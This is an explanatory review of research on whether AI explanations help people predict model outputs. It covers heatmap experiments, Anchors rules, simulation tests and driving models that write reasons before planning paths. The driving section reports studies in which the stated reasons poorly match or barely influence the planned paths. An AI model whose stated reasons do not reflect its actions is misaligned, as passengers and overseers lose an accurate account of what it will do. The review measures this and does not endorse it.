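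*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 such experiments done by February 2024. Of these, 47 compared showing people heatmaps with giving them no explanation. Heatmaps had some benefit in 26 of the 47, no effect in 33 and some harm in 14. These counts overlap because one experiment often had several results, and they don't reflect how large the effects were. Heatmaps helped most reliably when people had to find out that a classifier was relying on the wrong thing, such as the background. They consistently failed to help people understand why a classifier confused two similar classes. When people had to predict the classifier's output, no study found a benefit under all its conditions.

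The review covers older methods, and more than half of its studies included Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated Colin's design with 465 people and a new method. The method finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's answer. It then blurs parts of the photograph until each feature switches off, and draws a box around the part responsible. This is a more direct check than a gradient because it tests what happens when the evidence is removed.

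The new method had a utility of 1.25 on huskies and wolves, where people using it predicted 85.3% of the answers correctly, compared with 68.2% in the baseline group. It scored 1.10 on otters and beavers, which replaced the leaf photographs because those were no longer available. On kit foxes and red foxes it scored 0.98, and again no explanation beat the baseline. This fox result is weaker evidence than the earlier one because the baseline group was right about 86% of the time, against 60% in the earlier experiment, which left the explanations much less room to help.

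Geng and colleagues also retested *CRAFT*. Its utility on huskies and wolves was 0.89, compared with 1.53 in the original experiment. The groups were small, with 18 to 45 people each, and came from a different recruitment website. To keep the comparison fair, Geng and colleagues showed every method's results as boxes on the photograph, which may have hidden what made the *CRAFT* crops useful. A utility score seems to depend on the display, the photographs and the participants as well as on the method, so a gain of 10% or 20% in a single experiment is not a reliable estimate of the gain for another group of users.

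Many new heatmap papers test only whether a heatmap is legible or plausible, not whether it helps people forecast what the classifier will do. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named the object in a partly masked picture and chose the clearest heatmap. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), participants judged which of two objects a heatmap was about. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classifier.

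### Heatmaps of known correctness

With a real network, nobody knows for certain how correct a heatmap is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating the classifier. They generated random curves and added a peak or a valley to each at a random place. The simulated AI labelled a curve A if it had the added peak and B if it had the added valley. The curves were already full of peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily spot the added one. A heatmap marked it. In the fully correct heatmaps, the hot region lay right over the added shape. In the others, Baer and colleagues shifted the region sideways until the overlap was only 85%, 70% or 55%.

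Each of 200 people worked at one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's label after each guess, and then predicted its labels for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of heatmap | Average share of labels predicted | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
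| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap barely helped people predict the labels. The experiment did not show whether 85% overlap is worse than 100%. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% overlap or less, nobody got more than 15 right.

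Correctness therefore matters. Colin and colleagues found no such link between faithfulness and utility, but the two findings are compatible. Colin and colleagues compared whole methods, which also differ in how coarse and noisy their heatmaps are, and they had to estimate faithfulness indirectly. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the hot region. But they had no group without heatmaps, so their experiment can't show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none.

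The rule about peaks and valleys was as simple as the snow rule and held for every curve, yet even with perfect heatmaps more than half of the people failed to predict well. Even when a classifier follows a single rule, people evidently still have to see what the highlighted regions have in common, and snow is much easier to recognise than a particular kind of bump in a curve. The distinction Colin and colleagues draw between "where" and "what" does seem to matter here.

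Baer and colleagues showed people a heatmap of the curve whose label they had to predict, whereas Colin's participants predicted from the photograph alone. (Baer and colleagues describe the earlier experiment as if its participants had also predicted from explanations.) Baer's experiment therefore measures how well people can use an explanation to work out the output it belongs to, while Colin's measures whether they have learned something that carries over to inputs without an explanation. A person could know Baer's rule perfectly and still do little better than chance on a curve without a heatmap, because they would not know which peak or valley counted.

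People forecasting a real classifier usually have to predict its output on new photographs from explanations of old ones, as Colin's participants did. A program computes a heatmap by running the classifier on the photograph, so the output already exists before the heatmap is ready. Baer's 69% therefore doesn't measure how well people would make such forecasts.

Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to match the shapes under the hot region without being able to describe what they were doing. With heatmaps that were 85% correct, 17 people described the right rule, but only 8 of them predicted well. These mismatches are a reason for caution about the original husky study, which only counted the students who mentioned snow. People's sense of understanding was also a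 poor guide to how well they predicted. With heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

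## Anchors, rules that state where they apply

LIME doesn't specify which other inputs its weights and heatmaps apply to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) acknowledged this about LIME, their own earlier method, and offered a replacement. They had run LIME on a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews positive or negative. In a review containing "not bad", the word "not" counted towards "positive". A reader who expected "not" to count the same way in the next review, which contained "not good", would be wrong.

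The replacement is an if-then rule called an anchor. For the first review, the rule is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost certainly label it "positive". If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and the reader knows they can't tell what the classifier will do.

### Finding a rule

Let f be the classifier, x the input to explain and A a set of conditions that x meets. The program makes altered copies of x, and z stands for any one of them. For text, it swaps some words for random words of the same part of speech, favouring ones with similar meanings. For a table, it keeps the values that A mentions and takes the rest from real rows of data. Precision and coverage are then

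precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A )

coverage(A) = P( z meets A )

A is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Many rules may qualify, and the program looks for the one that applies most widely:

maximise coverage(A), subject to P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The program can only estimate precision from a sample of copies, so δ (0.05 in the paper) is the accepted risk that a rule falls short of τ. There are far too many possible rules to try them all, and the search builds them up one condition at a time:

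1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every copy.
2. Make a set of candidates by adding one condition that x meets, such as a word it contains.
3. Submit copies that meet each candidate to the classifier, and count how often the output stays the same. Spend most of the queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest precision.
5. If the program is confident that a candidate's precision is above τ, record it as an anchor, unless it already has one with wider coverage.
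6. Add another condition to the ten candidates and repeat, dropping any rule that already covers less than the best anchor.

The search always ends, because a rule that lists everything about x is an anchor, even though it is useless. In the paper, the search took from a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) shortens the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

Suppose a classifier labels "The soup was not bad" positive, and the program makes 1,000 copies of the sentence, giving each word a 50% chance of staying in each copy.

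| Words the rule requires | Copies it applies to | Coverage | Labelled positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 50% |
| soup | 500 | 50% | 255 | 51% |
| bad | 500 | 50% | 250 | 50% |
| not | 500 | 50% | 340 | 68% |
| not, bad | 250 | 25% | 240 | 96% |
| not, bad, soup | 125 | 12.5% | 121 | 97% |

No single word gives a precision near 95%, but "not" and "bad" together exceed it. Adding "soup" would halve the coverage and raise precision by less than one percentage point, so the program chooses the two-word rule. A score of 240 out of 250 leaves some doubt that the true precision is above 95%, so the program would test more copies with both words before choosing the rule. A user who would accept more errors might set τ at 0.65. The rule would then be just "not", which applies to twice as many copies but is wrong for about a third of them.

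A rule can be as short as one word. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a program what animal was in a photograph of a dog, and the anchor for its answer, "dog", was the word "What" from the question. The program also answered "dog" when they asked what floor was in the picture. Other outputs have no short rule. A model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine of the twelve facts in the record, so it applies to hardly anyone else.

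### Precision on altered copies and on real cases

The 95% was measured on altered copies, which may not resemble the inputs a user meets. All 1,000 copies in the soup example are five-word sentences built the same way. The rule also applies to "The waiter was not rude, but the soup was bad", because that sentence contains both words, yet the classifier could easily label it negative. The search would never have generated such a sentence. The 25% coverage is just as artificial, since far fewer than a quarter of real reviews contain both words.

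In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found that the released Anchors software by default replaces words with a meaningless placeholder and looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage. For one restaurant review, it returned the rule "great, not, bad, fine", with a precision of 0.97. About 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain those four words, but the precision was measured only on copies of that one review with some words replaced by the placeholder.

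Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, describe a model that sorts animals into classes. It classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Ignatiev and colleagues then used logical methods to search all possible inputs for exceptions. On two of their five datasets, more than 99% of anchors had at least one exception, and on two others more than 80% did. This test is harsh, because an anchor with 95% precision is allowed exceptions and many of the possible inputs would never occur. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports a more worrying result, from models simple enough for average precision to be calculated. At the usual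 setting of 0.95, the anchor software failed to produce rules that were both precise and short, and it often included variables that had played no part in the decision.

On other tables of data, anchors did much better. Ribeiro and colleagues found anchors for one set of cases and tested them on real cases that the search had not used, with three models for each of three datasets, on income, rearrest after prison and loans. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. When they also applied LIME's formulas to every new case, precision was between 65.7% and 81.0%. A single anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases, depending on the dataset and model, but a well-chosen set of ten covered about half the cases for one of the rearrest models. In *Nothing Else Matters*, the same researchers had already covered 65% of an income dataset and 81% of a hospital dataset with simple rules of this kind.

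For these tables, a few anchors come close to refuting the sceptic's third premise, that an explanation doesn't fit most new inputs or that users can't tell which ones it fits. Anchors are no more useful than LIME for photographs, because their conditions are also patches of one particular picture. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that such rules don't allow comparisons between images.

### A study in which people could decline to predict

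Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and rearrest models, the students looked through ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They predicted again after seeing one explanation, and once more after a second. Each student used LIME for one model and anchors for the other. They also predicted how a program would answer questions about two pictures. The students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

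Each cell below gives the percentage of predictions that were right, followed in brackets by the percentage of cases in which students made one.

| | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor | Two LIME explanations | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 (79.6) | 68.3 (89.2) | 100.0 (43.1) | 89.9 (78.5) | 87.4 (62.3) |
| Rearrest | 83.1 (63.5) | 98.1 (55.4) | 97.8 (24.6) | 72.9 (63.1) | 95.8 (45.4) |
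| First picture | 61.5 (39.8) | 57.5 (71.5) | 93.0 (31.9) | – | – |
| Second picture | 68.4 (30.8) | 76.3 (54.2) | 98.9 (27.3) | – | – |

Students with anchors were quick and seldom wrong. On the income model, they took 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after seeing one LIME explanation.

But multiplying the two percentages in each cell gives a different impression. Out of 100 income cases, students with one anchor made about 43 right predictions and no wrong ones. Students with one LIME explanation made about 61 right and 28 wrong, and students with no explanation made 44 right and 36 wrong. So the anchor prevented wrong predictions but did not increase the number of right ones. In all six comparisons in the table, LIME users made more right predictions than anchor users, though they usually made many more wrong ones too.

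### Hase and Bansal's stricter test

Hase and Bansal removed the "I don't know" option. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, trained them and screened them for understanding. Some took part twice, and the study collected 2,166 predictions in all. One classifier labelled film reviews positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

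- LIME's weights.
- Anchors.
- Prototypes, which show the known example that the model finds most similar to the input.
- Decision-boundary explanations, which change the input step by step until the output flips.
- A composite of the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for each altered input twice, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The classifier was right on half of the cases in both tests, and half of the alterations changed its output.

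The table shows how many percentage points students gained in the second round, with the margin of error at 95% confidence. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two split the same predictions by test.

| | Film reviews | Income table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.25 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
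| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.53 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income table and the prototypes' gain in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. The prototype gain is harder to compare with the others because prototypes require a model built to use them, so those students were predicting a somewhat different classifier from everyone else.

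The margins are wide because each combination of method and data had only about four people. Anchors could have lowered students' scores on the income table by 4 points or raised them by 14. The figures don't show that LIME is better than anchors either, since the gap between them is 6 points and each estimate is uncertain by almost 9. With 20 comparisons in the table, about one should look significant by chance. No group did the second round without explanations, so a gain could come partly from seeing the same cases twice. That effect was probably small, since many of the changes are close to zero.

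Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income table, the composite had the second-highest rating, 5.1, though it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, students who rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 were between 3 points less and 5 points more likely to predict correctly. Hase and Bansal caution that this doesn't prove there is no link, but a developer who asked users which explanations they liked would learn little about which ones help them predict the system's output.

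### Is it fair to force a prediction?

A narrow rule looks weak when people must answer every case. Suppose a student can predict 60% of outputs unaided and learns one anchor that covers 10% of cases with 95% precision. She scores 95% if she may decline the other cases, but only 0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 60 = 63.5% if she must answer them all. Hase and Bansal's study was far too small to detect that gain of 3.5 points. If she remembered enough anchors to cover 40% of cases, she would score 74%, a gain the study might well have detected. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that Ribeiro and colleagues' method for picking a varied set of examples might have helped, but they chose not to use it because two of the other methods had no equivalent.

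Anchors are also at a disadvantage in the counterfactual test because users can only use them to predict when an output will stay the same. The classifier gave a positive label to a review that called a film "bittersweet", and the anchor was that single word. The altered review had "teary" instead, along with other changes, so the anchor no longer applied. The classifier switched to negative, and students who had seen explanations of various kinds got only 7 of 13 answers right.

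Even so, an anchor that no longer applied was a useful clue in this test, because students knew that half of the alterations changed the output. Suppose 16 of 32 altered inputs have a changed output, and the anchor still applies to 8 of the unchanged ones and none of the changed ones. A student who answers "same" for those 8 and "changed" for the other 24 gets 24 right, or 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Anchors can therefore still help when students are forced to answer, though students may not have thought of using them this way.

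Whether Hase and Bansal's rule is fair depends on what the user can do instead of predicting. A loan officer can send a doubtful case to a colleague, so an explanation that shows her when not to predict is valuable. A pedestrian about to step in front of a self-driving car has to act on some expectation, even if no explanation covers the situation. But if people are allowed to decline, an anchor that applies to only one case in a thousand could earn a perfect score. Hase and Bansal's rule is better for testing whether explanations help people predict a system's outputs in general, because it also counts the outputs that a user cannot predict. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that people predict well where an anchor applies.

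### Later studies

Later researchers have repeated parts of this work, though none of the studies below showed anchors to people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained programs to predict the income model's outputs. With 32 training examples, the programs were right 99.8% of the time with LIME, 93.5% with anchors and 83.7% with neither. The order matches Hase and Bansal's, but the programs received explanations of the cases they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal deliberately withheld from students. LIME's weights largely reveal the answer in those cases. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) has the same problem, since people predicted at least 12.9% better when they saw explanations of the test items.

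Chen and colleagues also asked people, 20 for each kind of explanation, whether a model's output would rise if one variable in a table increased. People with LIME were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for people without explanations. This supports the finding that LIME helps with tables, at least when people can read the answer almost directly from the sign of a LIME weight.

For text, the negative result has held up in a larger study. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 people predicted whether a classifier would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. During training, they could edit a review and watch the output and the explanation change. A test item followed every two training items, so that people had less to remember. Participants predicted 57.1% of the outputs correctly without explanations and 56.4% with LIME. Even for a simple classifier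 that adds up a weight for each word, seeing the weights made no clear difference. A global explanation, a list of 20 telltale words for each label, shown along with highlighted words, didn't improve predictions either, but it did help people edit reviews to flip the label. Those who had trained with it could later do so for 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for those who had trained without explanations.

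*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) evaluated three other kinds of explanation with 244 people, using Hase and Bansal's before-and-after test. Even with 77 to 89 people per method, scores varied greatly from person to person, which suggests that groups of four were much too small.

Memory may partly explain why anchors helped so little in the forward test. Some of Hase and Bansal's students complained that they could not retain what they had learned. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on models with six variables, using either small decision trees or weights as global explanations. With the tree on screen, people correctly predicted 78.7% of a mushroom classifier's outputs, compared with 63.9% without it. People who had learned weights did about equally well with or without them on screen. On a wine classifier, people working from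 memory scored 72.3% after learning weights and 63.9% after learning rules. A short rule is easy to apply while people can read it, but 16 anchors, each with its own conditions, are probably harder to remember than the fact that education and age tend to raise the predicted income.

Stating a range does not guarantee that users will predict the system better either. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw explanations that gave, for each feature, a range within which the AI's prediction would change. Compared with people who saw no explanations, they estimated the true prices better and later chose to rely on the AI more often. But when they predicted the AI's price for new houses, with no explanation on screen, they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation.

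## Self-driving models that put their reasons into words

Anchors are little help with photographs, but a written reason can refer to things that recur across scenes. "Slow down because the light is red" gives a manoeuvre and its cause. A passenger might use it to predict what the car is about to do, or what it will do at the next red light. Several recent experiments address the first kind of prediction, but there is very little evidence on the second.

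### An early system and its dataset

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built one of the earliest driving networks to generate written reasons for their actions. They hoped that users could predict what the vehicle would do in most situations. They expected a rationalisation, which justifies an action after the fact, to help less with this than an explanation that draws on the system's internal state.

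Their driving network takes the last four frames from a dashboard camera and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. On the way, it divides the picture into 240 cells and gives each one an attention weight. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and only the weighted sum of the cells' features xᵢ goes on to the later layers:

y = Σ αᵢxᵢ

A cell with zero weight can't affect the driving. The weights therefore form a heatmap that is part of the calculation, although a cell with a large weight may make no difference to the result.

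A second network then writes a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". Kim and colleagues compared three ways of connecting it to the driving network:

- **Strong alignment.** The text network receives the features with the driving network's weights already applied, so both networks use the same parts of the picture.
- **Weak alignment.** The text network has its own weights βᵢ, and training penalises it for departing from the driving network's weights. The penalty is Σ αᵢ(log αᵢ − log βᵢ), which is zero when the two maps are identical.
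- **Rationalisation.** The text network has its own weights and no penalty.

All three versions also receive the driving network's two outputs, so the text always comes after the decision.

For training data, Kim and colleagues had people watch 6,984 clips of ordinary human driving, about 77 hours. The annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors and typed what the driver was doing and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that these reasons were observers' rationalisations, and that nobody can collect a network's true reasons this way.

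They scored the generated sentences by how closely the wording matched the annotators', and had three judges rate the explanations for 250 video segments. A majority of the judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% with rationalisation and 62.4% with strong alignment. Rationalisation thus did about as well as the other two, although its text network has no tie to the driving network's attention. Weak alignment had a clearer lead on one measure of wording, 69.5 to 62.0.

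These scores measure plausibility because they depend on what a person would write about a human driver. Nobody in the study used the sentences to predict what the network would do, in the same video or another.

### Text first, trajectory second

The driving VLAs of 2025 and 2026 reverse the order. They write their text before they plan the path, so the text can in principle shape the path. Four of them make the connection in different ways:

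- **AutoVLA** follows its text with action tokens, each of which stands for a small movement from a fixed list. The path is the continuation of the same sequence as the words.
- **ORION** answers several rounds of questions about the scene. Its language model then produces a planning vector, a list of numbers from which a separate planner generates the path. The planner receives this vector and never the words themselves.
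- **Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5**, both from Nvidia, write one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A separate network, which receives the language model's internal state, then turns random noise into a path in a series of small corrections.

In every case the part that plans the path also has access to the scene. If x is the scene (the camera images, the car's recent motion and any instructions), c the text and a the trajectory, the model produces them in two steps:

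c ~ p(c | x)  a ~ p(a | c, x)

Since both steps use the scene x, a model can learn to plan the path from x alone and ignore the text c. It would then produce the text and the path separately from the same scene.

### Editing the stated reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing c and leaving x alone. They recorded each model's text and path for a scene, fed an altered text back in and measured how far the path moved. They deleted the text, replaced it with a string of dots of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it ("nudge left" became "nudge right"), negated it with a fixed template, or pasted in a decision from another scene.

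A path may shift merely because the wording has changed. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtracted the shift that a paraphrase with the same meaning produced:

effect = D(path from edited text, original path) − D(path from paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. To compare models, the researchers expressed the effect as a share of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 m, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 m. The effect is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 m, or 20% of the shift from blanking.

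They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV. Each cell in the table below gives the effect as a percentage of the shift with blank cameras.

| | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
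| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no further than a paraphrase did. With Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the sentence made almost no difference, but changing its meaning made some. Even so, the largest effect of a changed meaning was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

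Comparing the effect with that of blanking the cameras makes it look smaller than it is. Blanking them removes every lane marking, vehicle and traffic light at once, and a sentence about a parked truck should not matter as much as that. On average, rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did. At the path's far end the difference was 2.09 m, more than half the width of a typical lane.

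The edited sentences were also usually false. If the text is changed to "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian on the crossing, a safe planner should go by the cameras. So a weak response to edited text isn't necessarily a fault in the driving, but it is evidence against the sentence being the cause of the manoeuvre.

However, a sentence that has no effect on the car's path could still help users predict it, provided the two reliably agree. Other drivers can predict a turn from a car's indicator, even though the indicator doesn't turn the wheels, because the same driver controls the indicator and the steering.

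### Removing the object that the text names

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene and let each model write new text. They looked for scenes in which the text named a single object, such as a stopped truck, as the reason for the manoeuvre. They then used an image editor to erase the object, its shadow and its reflections from every frame and camera view. They did this for 157 objects named in Alpamayo-1.5's texts, 164 in Alpamayo-R1's and 104 in AutoVLA's.

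The new texts no longer cited the missing objects, but the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated text about nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the text described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

This experiment comes close to the counterfactual simulation test. A passenger who read "nudge right due to the stopped truck" would presumably expect the car to stay in the middle of the lane without the truck. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the path changed in the way the original sentence implied, which would be the most useful figure, or how often the new text and the new path disagreed. A text generator can easily leave out an object that is no longer in the picture, and that omission is no evidence about the path.

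### Left, right and bends in the road

In a third comparison, which involved no editing, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text specified a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

| | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
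| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Changing what AutoVLA's text says about the manoeuvre has little effect on the path, but anyone who reads the text can correctly predict which side the path will end on about nine times in ten. Alpamayo-1.5's path does respond to the meaning of its text, yet it ends on the stated side no more often than chance.

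But the end of the path may be a poor measure of what "left" means in Alpamayo-1.5's explanations. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines a case in which the model generated the explanation that it would nudge left because a rubbish bin stuck out into the lane. The road curved to the right, so the path ended 6.58 m to the right of a straight line drawn from the front of the car, even though the car moved left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. The end of the path can also mislead on a straight road, if the car swings out around an obstacle and is back in the middle of its lane six seconds later.

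Yu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge whether Alpamayo-1.5's paths matched its text. When Claude had only the raw coordinates, it wrongly rejected 15 of 74 paths that human annotators had accepted. When it also had the car's position relative to its lane, it wrongly rejected 4.

AutoVLA's score may be partly due to easier manoeuvres. The gap of seven metres between "left" and "right" endpoints suggests turns at junctions, and the end of the path is a fair measure of those. By contrast, the Alpamayo examples that Manalu and colleagues print are mostly nudges within a lane. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions. If it is told to turn left, its text and path may agree because both follow the instruction, and a passenger who knows the route could predict the turn without reading the text.

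But bends can't explain the whole result, because over 155 scenes they should roughly cancel out, unless the car nudges left mainly on right-hand bends. If the nudges were as large as the one around the bin and lasted to the end of the path, the typical "left" and "right" endpoints should be about three metres apart, but they were one centimetre apart. Either the car had usually returned to its lane position by then, or it often didn't make the stated move. The figure of 71 in 155 is therefore not a reliable measure of how often Alpamayo-1.5 makes the moves it states, but it does show that "left" and "right" were almost useless for predicting where the car would be at the end of its plan.

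Human annotators found much better agreement between text and path when they looked at whole manoeuvres. Yu and colleagues collected 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's texts with their paths and set aside 50 texts that were unsafe to follow, incoherent or unsupported by the scene. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the remaining 100 cases. One annotator labelled most of the cases, and a second agreed on all ten that both checked for this match.

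Many of those manoeuvres were routine, such as keeping to the lane or following the vehicle in front, and a passenger could have predicted them without any text. Mismatches are still worth noticing, because 7 of the 26 paths that departed from the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it.

### Questions about causes

Another way to test a driving model's reasons is to question it. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving models and three general-purpose ones 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes. Some were about what affected the car, and others were about what would have happened if something had been different. In one example, a car goes through a green light, passing a parked vehicle and a pedestrian standing by a crossing. The light is affecting the car now, the pedestrian could affect it within a moment by stepping out, and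 the parked vehicle is merely visible.

The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Among the driving models, ImpromptuVLA did best with 69.3%, while ORION got 57.3% and Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9%. Four of the 13 models did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because Chembu and colleagues counted answers as wrong if their program couldn't read them.

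They then compared each model's score with how far its planned paths were from the recorded car's path, and found a correlation of −0.1. If models that understood scenes better also drove better, higher scores should go with smaller errors and the correlation should be strongly negative.

With 13 models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. More importantly, a comparison between models can't show whether any one model's text agrees with its own path, since a model could fail most of the quiz and still drive exactly as its text describes. The questions are also about the recorded car, which had a human driver, so even a perfect set of answers would not explain the model's own decisions. The benchmark does show that a passenger can't take a model's good driving as a sign that its remarks about causes are right.

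Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan a path under a changed assumption, for example that the light was red. ORION left its path essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo-1.5 changed its path appropriately in 16.8%, and the best model, WiseAD, in 48.7%. The cameras still showed the original scene, so the new assumption was stated only in words. The test is therefore more like Manalu's edited sentences than like the erased truck, and it doesn't show what the cars would do at an actual red light.

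### A disagreement about Alpamayo-1.5

The two studies contradict each other on whether Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its path. Manalu and colleagues found that the meaning of the text had a moderate effect, while Chembu and colleagues concluded that the model's planner never uses the text.

Chembu and colleagues tested whether the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 uses its written reasons to plan its path. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light at an open junction, they replaced the model's text with five alternatives, which called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the planner used the text, the five paths should have differed, but they were nearly identical. The text also had no effect on the paths of OpenREAD, another driving model, while it had camera images, but those paths began to spread out once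 the researchers hid the images.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because all of this comes from a single scene. The path could stay the same in many of the 349 scenes and still shift by 0.64 m on average, and a clear run through a green light might well be one of those scenes. Chembu and colleagues limit the finding to this scene in their main text and make the general claim only in their appendix.

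It is harder to explain why Alpamayo-1.5's path still didn't respond to the text when the images and the record of its recent motion were both hidden, leaving it no other information. Perhaps the planner breaks down without its usual inputs, or perhaps the inserted text never reached it. Manalu and colleagues guarded against faults of this kind by sending the paraphrases and the edits through the same channel, and the two had different effects. Yu and colleagues also cite a third study, *VLADriveBench*, which found that text shapes Alpamayo-1.5's actions but not ORION's. On balance, the text probably has some influence on Alpamayo-1.5, though much less than the cameras.

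### Training the text and the path to agree

Weak agreement might be a fault of how developers have trained these models, which they could correct. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to do so. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a stated manoeuvre before it plans a path. Five links should then hold:

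1. The description fits the scene.
2. The justification fits the description.
3. The stated manoeuvre fits the justification.
4. The path fits the stated manoeuvre.
5. The path fits the justification.

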